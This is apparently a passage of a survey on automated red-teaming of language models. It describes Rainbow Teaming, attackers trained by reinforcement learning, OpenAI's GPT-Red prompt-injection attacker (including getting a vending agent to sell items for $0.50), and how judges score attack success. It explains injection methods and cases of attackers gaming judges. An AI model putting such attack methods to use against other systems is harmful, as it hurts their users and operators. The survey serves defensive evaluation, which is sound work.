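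The archive in their main experiment had 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. A model wrote a starting prompt for every cell. The program then repeated these steps 2,000 times:

1. Pick a stored prompt at random and choose a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
2. Have a model rewrite the prompt to fit the new risk category, and then again to fit the new attack style.
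3. Discard the result if its wording is too close to the original.
4. Send the new prompt to the target.
5. Have a judge compare the target's reply with its reply to the prompt already in the chosen cell. The judge votes several times, with the order of the replies swapped.
6. If the new reply is more unsafe, replace the old prompt with the new one.

In the lamp shop, a polite customer's request for a refund might become an angry customer's demand for a discount. Attacks often need only small changes to work in a neighbouring cell, which is the main reason to start from a stored prompt.

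The judge compares replies because models agree with people more often when comparing two answers than when scoring one. A fixed scale also has a maximum, and once a stored prompt reaches it, no later prompt can score higher.

By the end, about 92% of the stored prompts worked against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. All four models date from 2023 or 2024. These percentages cover only the prompts the program kept, one per cell from an average of 20 attempts, so the 92% is not comparable with RainbowPlus's 11% success rate, which counts all attempts.

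Success rates were far below the archive's when the goals were more specific. Samvelyan and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench and collected four replies to each. The benchmark's classifier labelled eight of the prompts successful, while Llama Guard labelled 66 successful. The difference shows how much the measured success rate depends on the judge.

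The similarity check in step 3 made the stored prompts more varied but somewhat less successful. Without it, 99% of them worked, but the measure of repeated wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the program copied its best prompts into many cells with few changes.

The researchers also used 1,200 archived prompts to train Llama 2 to refuse. The success rate of 300 prompts they had set aside fell from 92% to 0.3%, but a new search against the retrained model still reached 39%. The new search did better than the 300 old prompts because it adapted to the retrained model.

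Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell before writing the prompt, so it doesn't need a classifier to sort prompts afterwards. Samvelyan and colleagues considered this an advantage, since classifiers make mistakes and an undirected model might ignore whole categories. But the method assumes that the rewritten prompt fits the chosen cell. There is some evidence that it does for risk categories. When attacks counted as successful only if Llama Guard classified the reply as breaking the rule for the assigned category, the success rate against Llama 2 was still 95%. That check did not cover attack styles.

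Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, sort finished prompts into a grid of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, or 154 cells. One model identifies the risk category from the prompt and the reply, and another identifies the style from the prompt. They also train four attackers that specialise in different styles, rewarding them for drawing harmful replies in the assigned cell. Every 400 training steps, the program reassigns each style to the attacker that produces it most often.

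Against Llama-3.1-8B, the specialised attackers' prompts reached 96% of the cells, compared with 74% for GFlowNets, the best earlier training method tested, and 40% for Rainbow Teaming. The best prompt in each cell had a harmfulness score between 0 and 1, and these scores added up to 102.2 for the specialised attackers, 80.2 for GFlowNets and 32.1 for Rainbow Teaming. Dividing these totals by the number of filled cells gives an average of about 0.69 for the specialised attackers and 0.70 for GFlowNets. The specialised attackers' advantage over GFlowNets therefore came from reaching more cells, not from stronger attacks within them.

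Rainbow Teaming's 40% is surprising, because the original method starts with a prompt in every cell. Many of its prompts may not have fitted their intended cells. The models that sorted them may also have made mistakes, and Wang and colleagues used a different grid and different starting prompts. Reading a sample of the prompts would help separate these explanations.

### When the archive is full but the labels are wrong

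Suppose the lamp shop builds an archive and fills every cell with a successful attempt. A classifier sorted the attempts by topic, but it sometimes puts refund requests under deliveries because they mention a delivery date.

Even a small classifier error rate can fill most of a cell's successes with misfiled attempts. Suppose the shop made 200 attempts about refunds, with a 30% success rate, and 200 about deliveries, with a 1% success rate. If the classifier misfiles 5% of the refund attempts as delivery attempts, the delivery cell receives ten of them, and about three will have succeeded. The 200 real delivery attempts produce about two successes. Refund requests are then fewer than 5% of the attempts in the delivery cell but about 60% of its successes, so an archive that keeps one success at random will more likely than not keep a refund request.

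The promises in the archive are still real, and the shop should fix whatever caused them. But the archive now misrepresents where the assistant fails. The shop may mistake the refund problem for a new delivery problem, while the two real delivery failures have probably dropped out of the archive. A program that favours weak cells will also search deliveries less, because that cell already seems to hold a strong attack.

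Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell in advance, which removes the classifier's mistakes, but attacks can still end up in the wrong cell. An attacker told to write about deliveries can go back to writing about refunds, and the program will store the result under deliveries.

Wang and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the model that labelled attack styles. They had a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, relabel the prompts, then recalculated the totals. The specialised attackers' total fell from 102.2 to 96.2 on Llama-3.1-8B, from 93.9 to 91.9 on Gemma-2-9B and from 130.2 to 117.4 on Qwen2.5-7B. These attackers still beat the two other trained methods on every target, which is good evidence that the ranking did not depend on one model's quirks.

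It is weaker evidence that the individual labels were right. If the second model had swapped the labels of two equally harmful prompts, the total would not have changed. Both models could also make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues leave testing the style labels against human feedback for future work.

Archives can also record failed attempts as successes. When Samvelyan and colleagues built archives for cybersecurity, an automated judge marked every prompt as successful against all four targets. Human experts put the success rate at 94% and 92% for the two smaller targets and 80% for the two larger ones. Even if every prompt was in the right cell, one in five entries in the larger targets' archives was probably wrongly marked as successful.

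The lamp shop can check its archive by having someone read the winning attempt in every cell, which is a small job because even the largest of these archives had only 154 cells. If a winner is in the wrong cell, the shop can move it and look for a replacement in the log, if the log kept the losing attempts. Reading the winners won't reveal real delivery failures that the classifier filed under another topic, so the shop should also read a random sample of the discarded attempts.

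## Training an attacker to pursue assigned goals

Most of the methods so far change only what the attacker receives, such as its instructions or starting prompts. Developers can also train the attacker, usually by reinforcement learning. After the judge scores each reply, training adjusts the attacker's parameters to make prompts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on success, the attacker tends to settle on a few prompts that work and repeat them with small changes, which researchers call mode collapse.

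### Why attackers repeat themselves

In 2022, Perez and colleagues collected half a million questions from an untrained model and also trained an attacker, giving it a higher reward the more offensive a classifier estimated the chatbot's reply to be. The most successful version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the untrained model. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because it had learned to keep asking what people would do if nobody could see them.

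An attacker rewarded only for success does best by repeating its most effective message. For example, one message might get the lamp-shop assistant to promise a refund 60% of the time, while nine others each work 50% of the time. An attacker that uses all ten equally will succeed in 51% of attempts, while one that sends only the best message will succeed in 60%. Training therefore pushes the attacker towards a single message, although the shop would learn more from seeing all ten.

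The usual remedy is a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Training then maximises the average of this quantity:

*R* − β × KL

Here *R* is the reward, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the trained attacker's choices differ from the original model's, and β is the weight of the penalty. The best attacker under this rule gives each message a probability proportional to its original probability times *e* to the power *R*/β. Take two messages that the original model was equally likely to write, with success rates of 60% and 50%. If β is 1, the trained attacker chooses the more successful one about 52% of the time, so training has hardly changed it. If β is 0.02, it chooses that one more than 99% of the time.

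Perez and colleagues used such a penalty at three strengths, and the collapse onto "invisible" happened at the weakest. At the strongest, the attacker's questions were about as varied as those of paid human adversaries and about as likely to draw offensive replies. But the penalty also keeps the attacker close to a model that may not be good at attacking.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, kept the penalty but added bonuses for trying something new:

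Reward = *R* − β × KL + entropy bonus + novelty of wording + novelty of meaning

The entropy bonus is larger for prompts that the attacker was unlikely to write, which keeps its choices fairly random. The two novelty terms compare each prompt with all the earlier ones, one by counting shared sequences of words and the other by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. Each term has its own weight. A prompt loses novelty every time the attacker repeats it, so repeating it gradually becomes less rewarding than writing something new. Randomness alone would not prevent repetition, since an attacker could keep choosing at random among the same few prompts.

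When the target had to continue film reviews, the curious attacker drew about as many toxic replies as ordinary reinforcement learning did, with much more varied prompts. When the targets had to follow instructions, the attacker also drew more toxic replies. Hong and colleagues tried rewarding variety in the target's *replies* too, but this made the prompts little more varied. The attacker was a version of GPT-2 with only 137 million parameters, and a hate-speech classifier decided which replies were toxic, so the effects may not be the same size in current systems.

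A novelty bonus also does little for steerability, because it pushes the attacker away from prompts it has already written without letting the tester choose what it tries next.

### A separate reward for every goal

Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI divided the problem into two parts. They produced a varied list of goals first and then trained an attacker to achieve whichever goal it received. The method works like this:

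1. A language model writes goals, each with a yes-or-no question for checking success. It can invent them from a few examples or extract them from existing red-teaming data.
2. The attacker receives one goal and a simple example of an attack, which is usually too plain to work.
3. The attacker writes a prompt, the target replies, and another model answers the yes-or-no question about the reply.
4. The attacker learns whether it succeeded and whether its prompt was too similar to earlier ones. It then tries the same goal again, for a total of five attempts.
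5. The training program updates the attacker using the reward for each attempt.

For the lamp shop, the goal might be a refund on a lamp bought six weeks ago, and the question might be "Does this reply promise a refund?" The reward has four parts:

Reward = *success* × *similarity to the example* × *difference from earlier attempts* × *brevity*

- *Success* is the probability that the judging model gives to the answer "yes". For attempts to obtain unsafe content, the researchers averaged this with a score from OpenAI's Moderation API, a general filter for harmful text.
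- *Similarity to the example* applies only to the first attempt at a goal. The examples differ from goal to goal, so staying near them keeps the attacker from writing the same prompt for every goal.
- *Difference from earlier attempts* applies from the second attempt on. It is 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt, which the program then rescales. In one version, the program first removes the part of each prompt's numerical representation that reflects its goal, so the attacker earns this reward only by changing its style.
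- *Brevity* runs from 0.5 to 1 and is lower for long prompts, because the attacker could otherwise make prompts look different by adding irrelevant text.

Multiplying the parts keeps the attacker from getting a high reward when it scores poorly on any of them. An attempt that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for difference gets a reward of 0.09, while one that scores 0.5 for both gets 0.25. If the program added the scores instead, both attempts would get 1.0.

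The researchers trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 and used them against GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model. The results for unsafe content are below. On both diversity measures, a higher score means the prompts differ more.

| Attacker | Diversity | Diversity of style | Success by the general filter | Success at the assigned goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with an example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% | not reported |
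| Rewarded only for success | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% | 0% |
| Curiosity bonuses | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% | 1% |
| Goal rewards, one attempt | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% | 15% |
| Goal rewards, repeated attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% | 3% |
| Goal rewards, repeated attempts, style bonus | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% | 3% |

The untrained attacker wrote varied prompts that almost never worked, while the attacker rewarded only for success wrote very similar prompts that nearly always worked. Adding goal rewards lowered success by seven percentage points but made the prompts much more diverse. Training on repeated attempts increased diversity again and lowered success by another three to ten points. The size of these drops is uncertain because the researchers trained each attacker only three times, and success often varied by five to 13 points between runs. The curious attacker's success varied by 42 points, and its prompts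 looked fairly uniform to the researchers despite their higher diversity scores.

The last column matters most for steerability. The goal-trained attackers made GPT-4 Turbo produce output that the filter flagged in at least 79% of attempts, but the reply met the assigned goal in only 3% to 15%. Some of the other attempts may have pursued the goal and failed, but after reading examples, Beutel and colleagues concluded that the attackers had largely ignored the goals and learned to trigger the filter.

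Averaging the goal and filter scores inside the *success* term probably contributed. An attempt that ignored its goal but fully triggered the filter would still score 0.5 for success. Multiplying the two scores would have reduced that to 0, which is the reason the researchers gave for multiplying the other parts. But multiplication might have left the attacker with little to learn from, because nearly every reward would be close to zero if hardly any early attempts met their goals.

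A second experiment avoided this conflict. The attacker planted instructions in outside material, such as a web page, to make the target do something irrelevant, like adding a certain link to its answer. No general filter can recognise such failures, because the same link might be right for another user, so only the goal's own question measured success. The trained attackers achieved their assigned goals in 32% to 42% of attempts, compared with 2% for the untrained one. The tests included goals and a type of outside material that the trained attackers had not seen in training.

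These figures are better evidence that rewards can steer an attacker towards assigned goals. They also suggest that writing a reward for each goal is not enough if the attacker can score well without achieving the goal. For example, it could exploit the judge's mistakes, which Beutel and colleagues call an open problem.

### Goals outside the training set

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, which NVIDIA researchers published in April 2026, describes an attacker meant to accept any goal in plain language without further training. Such an attacker would let a company test for failures it thinks of after the attacker has been trained.

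For each goal, a large model, Qwen3-235B, writes specific examples, ways of disguising the request, and a rubric of five yes-or-no questions. A template combines the goal with one example and one disguise. If the goal is "get the assistant to promise something it shouldn't", an example might be free delivery, and the attacker would have to write a message that tries to obtain that promise.

The attacker was Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model with ordinary safety training. During training, it received a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for output that the program couldn't parse as an attack. A judge model used the rubric to decide which attacks had succeeded.

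The training goals were mostly kinds of offensive speech, such as insults and threats. The new goals were mostly about code, such as malware and programs that import software packages that don't exist. The researchers measured success on the new goals with detectors from garak, an open-source testing tool. These detectors rely largely on pattern matching, and the attacker had never received rewards from them.

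| Goals | Untrained attacker | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 34% | 85% |
| New | 21% | 29% |

Training raised the attacker's success rate by about 51 percentage points on familiar goals but only eight on new ones. This trained version reached 29% on the new goals, and another reached 38%. The 29% is probably the fairer estimate, because the researchers chose that version using only familiar goals. The comparison between familiar and new goals is less certain, because the type of goal and the method of judging changed at the same time.

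The detectors' mistakes also make the eight-point gain hard to interpret. The malware detector checks only whether the reply contains code, so it can count harmless scripts as successes. It also misses code in languages it has no patterns for. The researchers would have preferred human evaluation but point out that judging these replies often takes a security expert.

Some new goals had a success rate of 0% for every attacker, partly because the instructions had drifted from the original goal. One goal was to make the target put private data into an image's address, and the detector looked for an image. But the model that prepared the instructions often left the image out, so an attacker could follow them perfectly and still score zero. A tester should therefore compare the final instructions with the original goal before blaming the attacker for poor adherence.

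Giving the attacker many goals seemed to discourage shortcuts. In earlier experiments, malware was the only goal and the garak detector provided the reward. The attacker learned to make vague requests for a security script because the detector counted any code as a success. The researchers found little of this behavior after training on many goals with rubrics.

The best attackers trained to pursue assigned goals produced slightly less diverse successful attacks than the untrained model did. A diversity bonus improved both variety and success on new goals in one setup. When the researchers added it to their best setup, training collapsed, and the attacker rarely succeeded even on familiar goals. Three passes through the training data worked best for familiar goals, but success on some new goals peaked earlier.

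### GPT-Red and self-play

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained on a much larger scale. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. It specialises in prompt injection, in which text from a less trusted source is meant to override the instructions a model should follow.

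Its training method is self-play, in which the attacker and its targets improve by competing. As the targets learn to resist an attack, the attacker has to find another. Each round has seven steps:

1. A program picks a task, such as finding information in a set of documents, and a target to carry it out.
2. The program chooses where the attack will go and assigns the attacker a goal, such as making the target send a secret key to an outside server.
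3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the target, sees what happens and revises it. Only the final version counts.
4. Automated checks look for broken rules. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. The program inserts the final attack, and the target continues its task from that point.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it has achieved the goal. The target earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task.
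7. The training program updates both models.

Rewarding the target for finishing its task keeps it from learning to refuse everything. Letting the attacker revise its drafts also helps, since an untrained attacker in a separate test did better by revising one attack over several queries than by making the same number of independent attempts.

The attacker can normally edit only a single tool result or a small set of unprotected files. If the lamp-shop assistant could read email, the attacker might control the text of one message but not the returns policy or the assistant's standing instructions. An attacker that could change anything might win by rewriting the assistant's instructions, which no customer could do.

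The checks also cover details such as length and format. When the goal is to obtain forbidden content, they reject prompts that already contain it and only ask for a translation, since the reply would give the user nothing new. Without such checks, training would reward the attacker for cheating. Wallace and colleagues consider the checks highly effective, but they base this on qualitative inspection rather than an error rate.

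In early experiments with a single target, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. An attack that works on the only target can keep earning rewards until that target learns to resist it. When there are several targets that resist different attacks, no single attack works on all of them, so the attacker does better by probing each target for its weaknesses.

The researchers tested this explanation by training an early attacker against nine fixed targets, then trying the attacks it found for each target on the other eight. Many did not transfer well, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to individual targets. Running the same transfer test on an attacker trained against one target would strengthen the evidence. Wallace and colleagues report that attackers trained against a fixed target did worse against unfamiliar models and collapsed more often, but don't show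 those results.

### How well GPT-Red attacks

To compare GPT-Red with people, the researchers used scenarios from a 2025 competition on indirect prompt injection, where human red teamers had attacked a range of models. They removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. The accompanying blog post, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%.

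Wallace and colleagues caution that this result does not mean GPT-Red is better than human red teamers in general. The test supplied the scenarios in advance, and people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. Some of GPT-Red's lead also came from being able to test drafts on the target. Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could query the target. GPT-Red did better still, so its training seems to have helped as well.

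A smaller test gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 the same tools and had both try to make a coding agent leak data in ten new scenarios, with three runs each. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This is only one system, but it shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a deployed agent.

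### How well GPT-5.6 resists

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, after using earlier versions of the attacker on several previous models. To test whether GPT-5.6 had learned more than a list of known attacks, the researchers withheld some material from training. They ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained on the weaker half and saved the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and the entire area of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs software tools.

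| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and coding tasks | Resisted just over 50% to 89%, depending on the test |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the competition scenarios | Under 4% succeeded |
| Human-written attacks from the competition | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

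OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, where the attack comes in the conversation itself. On OpenAI's hardest direct prompt injection benchmark, it failed a sixth as often as the best production model from four months earlier. According to OpenAI, the model kept its normal capabilities and did not achieve these results by refusing legitimate requests.

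The failure rates range from zero to nearly 50% because the tests differ so much. The held-out attacks are unusually hard to resist, since the researchers selected many of them for having succeeded against a target. The results on them show that GPT-5.6 learned to resist some attacks stronger than those it trained on, but that a determined attacker could still find many that work.

The result of under 4% is more informative than a replay of old prompts because it comes from fresh attacks, which GPT-Red could revise after seeing GPT-5.6's responses. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. An attacker that also trained against GPT-5.6 would probably succeed more often. When Samvelyan and colleagues retrained Llama 2 on attacks from their archive, old prompts almost stopped working, but a new search still succeeded 39% of the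 time. Wallace and colleagues point out that their test left out the additional safeguards used in real products, which biases the result the other way, toward a higher success rate.

The human-written attacks are the only ones in the table that clearly came from a source other than GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, which is a good sign, but their writers targeted older models and had no chance to adapt the attacks to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red has also had less training in long conversations, image-based attacks and attempts to obtain forbidden content, so its results are weaker evidence about those risks.

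### Control and outside checks

Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red as "highly controllable" when given examples or general guidance on which strategy to use. They base this on qualitative inspection and give no adherence rate. A simple test would be to assign each of several strategies to an equal number of attempts and count how many attempts used the assigned one. They also rely on inspection for their claim that GPT-Red produces diverse attacks within the same scenario.

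There is better evidence that GPT-Red pursues assigned *goals*. Its reward for prompt injection depends on achieving the particular goal within the rules, not on a general harmfulness score that could be easier to raise. Its success in 84% of the competition scenarios would be hard to explain if it often ignored the assigned goal. A safety team could therefore reasonably use GPT-Red to look for data leaks or unauthorised purchases, but would have to check whether the attempts covered the requested strategies.

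Nearly all these results come from OpenAI testing its own attacker against its own models. The company keeps GPT-Red internal so that malicious users can't exploit its abilities. That is a sensible precaution, but outsiders can't repeat the tests without OpenAI's help. As of early October 2026, nobody outside the company seems to have published an evaluation of GPT-Red.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 says that human experts and external testers looked for gaps in the model's safeguards. It also reports an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many forbidden requests, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip. This testing doesn't independently confirm GPT-Red's success rates or the claim that testers can control it. An outside group could check both by running GPT-Red under supervision, using scenarios, strategies and judges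 chosen by the group.

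## What counts as a successful attack

GPT-Red's success rates, like all the others so far, depend on what the tester counts as a success. Researchers use the word for at least four outcomes:

- the target did not refuse
- the target did what the attacker asked
- the target's output could cause harm
- a harmful action took place

An attempt can produce some of these outcomes without the others.

| What happened | Did not refuse | Did what was asked | Text could cause harm | Harmful action took place |
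|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request for fake news gets an obvious joke | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| A request for bomb-making instructions gets a sauce recipe | Yes | No | No | No |
| A request for malware gets confident instructions that don't work | Yes | In appearance | Unlikely | No |
| An agent says it sent out a private file but didn't | Yes | No | Unlikely | No |
| An agent sends out the file and reports only that it has finished its task | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

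The joke and the recipe come from *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026). The joke was a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, with a note that it was false. The researchers' standard for success depends on the severity of the request. For weapons or hacking, a reply that gives steps towards the goal counts as a success even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news, a reply counts only if the text could cause harm. The faulty malware instructions therefore count, but the joke and the recipe don't.

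Other rules are defensible for other purposes. A developer checking whether safety training is still effective may want to count the faulty instructions as successes, because the model complied and its next answer might be correct. Somebody estimating the danger to the public would care more about whether the instructions work.

### Borrowed definitions of harm

Many studies never state their rule for what counts as a successful attack. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming language models and agents, 66 of which report an attack success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harm, 23 took one from earlier work, 18 left it to the judge model, and 23 gave none (some papers combined approaches). In one of the judge prompts, the model must rate a text's harmfulness from 1 to 5 without seeing the request, so its score cannot show whether the text did what the attacker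 asked.

The review covers major-conference papers that describe their work as red-teaming, based on a June 2025 search. The proportions may differ in company reports and preprints.

### Eight judges and the same replies

Wan and colleagues gave eight common judges the same replies to see how much the choice of judge matters. They sent 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely reused set, to a Llama 2 and a Llama 3 model, using two kinds of attack. For one attack, which adds a machine-optimised string to each request, the first author read all 1,040 replies and labelled 48 as successes. The table shows five of the eight judges.

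| Judge | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Missed successes | False alarms | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o with written criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

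Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters here because successes are rare. OpenAI Moderation agreed with the first author on 960 of the 1,040 replies, or 92.3%. The author marked 4.6% of replies as successes, so a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the author on 95.4%. OpenAI Moderation marked 5.6% as successes. Two judges who picked replies at random at those rates would agree 90.3% of the time, so kappa is (0.923 − 0.903) ÷ (1 − 0.903), or about 0.21. The judge that never flagged anything would have a kappa of 0.

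All eight judges gave the same verdict on 928 replies, but nearly all of these were failed attacks, which were easier to judge. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes.

Llama 2 was more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3 according to the HarmBench classifier, but less than half as vulnerable according to OpenAI Moderation. The human labels showed little difference between the models (p = 0.66). Only OpenAI Moderation's gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the evidence that the two judges rank the models in opposite orders is weaker than the percentages suggest.

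OpenAI Moderation, which judges only the reply, flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that the author had not counted as successes. Thirty-two were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. These flags look like errors, probably because the refusals mention bombs. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 successes, and 14 of those misses were replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. The classifier may apply a stricter definition of misinformation. In one disputed case, Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody.

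Searching for refusal phrases also causes errors in both directions. The search counts any reply without a listed phrase as a success, including the sauce recipe. But the list contains "never" and "is not", so a harmful answer that includes either one counts as a refusal.

All the kappa values measure agreement with one person's labels. The first author wrote her rule after a pilot on 520 other replies, fixed it before labelling, and did not see the judges' verdicts while she labelled, which makes it less likely that she favoured any of them. But another person might have judged success differently, and GPT-4o's kappa of 0.81 may partly reflect written criteria that happened to resemble hers. Wan and colleagues therefore treat the labels as a reference point and not as the truth. A second annotator could test them with little effort by labelling only the 112 disputed replies.

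### Scoring how useful an answer is

When an attack translates a request into a less common language, the target model may not refuse but still fail to give a useful answer. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried such an attack on three small open models, with 50 requests each. Its success rate was 96.0% when measured by a search for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a model judged how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers also read 50 final replies from one target, and 31 of them only translated the request back into English.

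The scoring rules for that second judge come from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They had tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for translation into Scots Gaelic and found GPT-4's replies mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their judging model decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates it from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. The program rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combines them:

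Score = (1 − *refused*) × (*specific* + *convincing*) ÷ 2

*Refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so every refusal scores 0. A rambling answer rated lowest on both scales also scores 0. An answer rated 5 for being specific and 3 for being convincing scores (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2, or 0.75.

Souly and colleagues compared automated scores with human ratings of 1,361 replies, using the median of five people's ratings for each reply. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores based on searching for refusal phrases were on average 0.48 higher than the human ratings, while StrongREJECT scores were 0.01 higher.

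One reason for the large gap is that attacks that were better at preventing refusals tended to make the target less capable. This pattern appeared when 37 attacks were applied to a model without safety training, which would have answered anyway, and to ordinary multiple-choice questions for GPT-4o. An attacker who needs working code may therefore gain little from a method that prevents refusals but makes the answers worse.

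The rubric doesn't fully solve the problem of confident but useless instructions, because a judge that doesn't know the subject may find a fluent but wrong answer "convincing" and give it full marks. Souly and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing questions that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less. That makes checking easier, but it leaves out the specialist questions where mistakes are hardest to spot. Human annotators have the same difficulty. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who can tell whether a piece of code would work may accept a made-up claim about an unfamiliar country.

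A rubric can also be the more lenient judge. Nguyen and colleagues used both a rubric judge and a classifier trained on human preferences to score an attack that wraps requests in fiction. The attack's success rate was 37.3% according to the rubric judge and zero according to the classifier. They had not validated either judge on these replies, so it is unclear which is more accurate.

StrongREJECT still performs fairly well. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies, using the same underlying model for every judge that needed one. StrongREJECT's rubric came second on both, matching the human labels for 89.5% and 93.0% of replies. A newer method, JADES, matched 92.3% and 95.2%. It splits the request into smaller, weighted questions and scores the answer to each separately, so a long reply that leaves out the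 essential step can lose most of its marks. JADES's developers created one of the two datasets, but it also did best on the other.

### Where to put the cutoff

Converting graded scores into a success rate requires a cutoff. Wan and colleagues applied two cutoffs to the same set of ratings, which one judge had given on a five-point scale. Counting every rating of 3 or more as a success gave a rate of 4.6%. Counting only the maximum rating, as some papers do, gave 1.3%, and kappa fell from 0.65 to 0.31.

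A different judge, which scored replies from 0 to 10, was much less sensitive to the cutoff. Its measured attack success rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% because most of its scores were near 0 or 10. A tester can therefore learn how much the cutoff matters by counting the replies that score near it.

The choice is usually whether to count partial answers. Mu counted partly successful replies as successes and used JADES's published cutoff of 0.25. Nguyen and colleagues required a score above 0.5 from their rubric judge. The cutoffs aren't directly comparable because the scales differ, but lowering either one would count more partial answers as successes. In the lamp shop, "you should have no trouble getting your money back" might score 3 out of 5 and "we will refund you today" might score 5. The shop should decide whether the weaker sentence is a promise before it sees the success rates,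 or it may be tempted to pick the cutoff that makes the assistant look better.

### Scoring the request and the reply separately

StrongREJECT contains only requests that AI companies forbid. In cybersecurity, though, the same request may come from a defender or an attacker. For example, both use port scanners, which find the open entry points on a network.

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the company Scale AI grades attacks. Graders score the user's request before they read the reply, because a harmless reply could make the same request look more innocent than a dangerous one would. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who gets an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while a user who gets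 working code only has to find a target.

The two scores together determine how serious the failure is. Giving the user a working scanner that could be used in an attack is a medium-severity failure if they asked to check their own code, but a critical failure if they named a target. Graders score the whole conversation, since an attacker can split a tool into parts that look harmless separately. They also count refusals of legitimate requests as failures.

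In September 2026, Scale AI tested six models with 1,849 prompts written by people. The highest violation rate was 44%, for an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. A language model gave each reply a single verdict, counting it as a violation if it was offensive in orientation and specific enough to act on, so these results don't test the two-score method. Each test was a single message, so scoring whole conversations made no difference. Scale AI sells red-teaming to AI companies, businesses and public bodies, and the post describes that service, so the company has a commercial interest in showing that models need such testing.

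How much a reply helps an attacker also depends on what else is available. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards against hacking. One of its four measures is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak got a model to find the flaw before any other tool could, it would rate as severe. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same output would add nothing and the jailbreak would get the lowest rating. Old attacks in a log may therefore need new severity ratings even if the replies and the criterion stay the same.

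### Checking what an agent did

An agent can act as well as write, and its account of what it did may be wrong. The most direct check is to look at the system it was working in. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GreyZone*, built such checks into 46 attack scenarios for ten open-source agent applications, including an online shop, a banking assistant and an email assistant. A typical check works like this:

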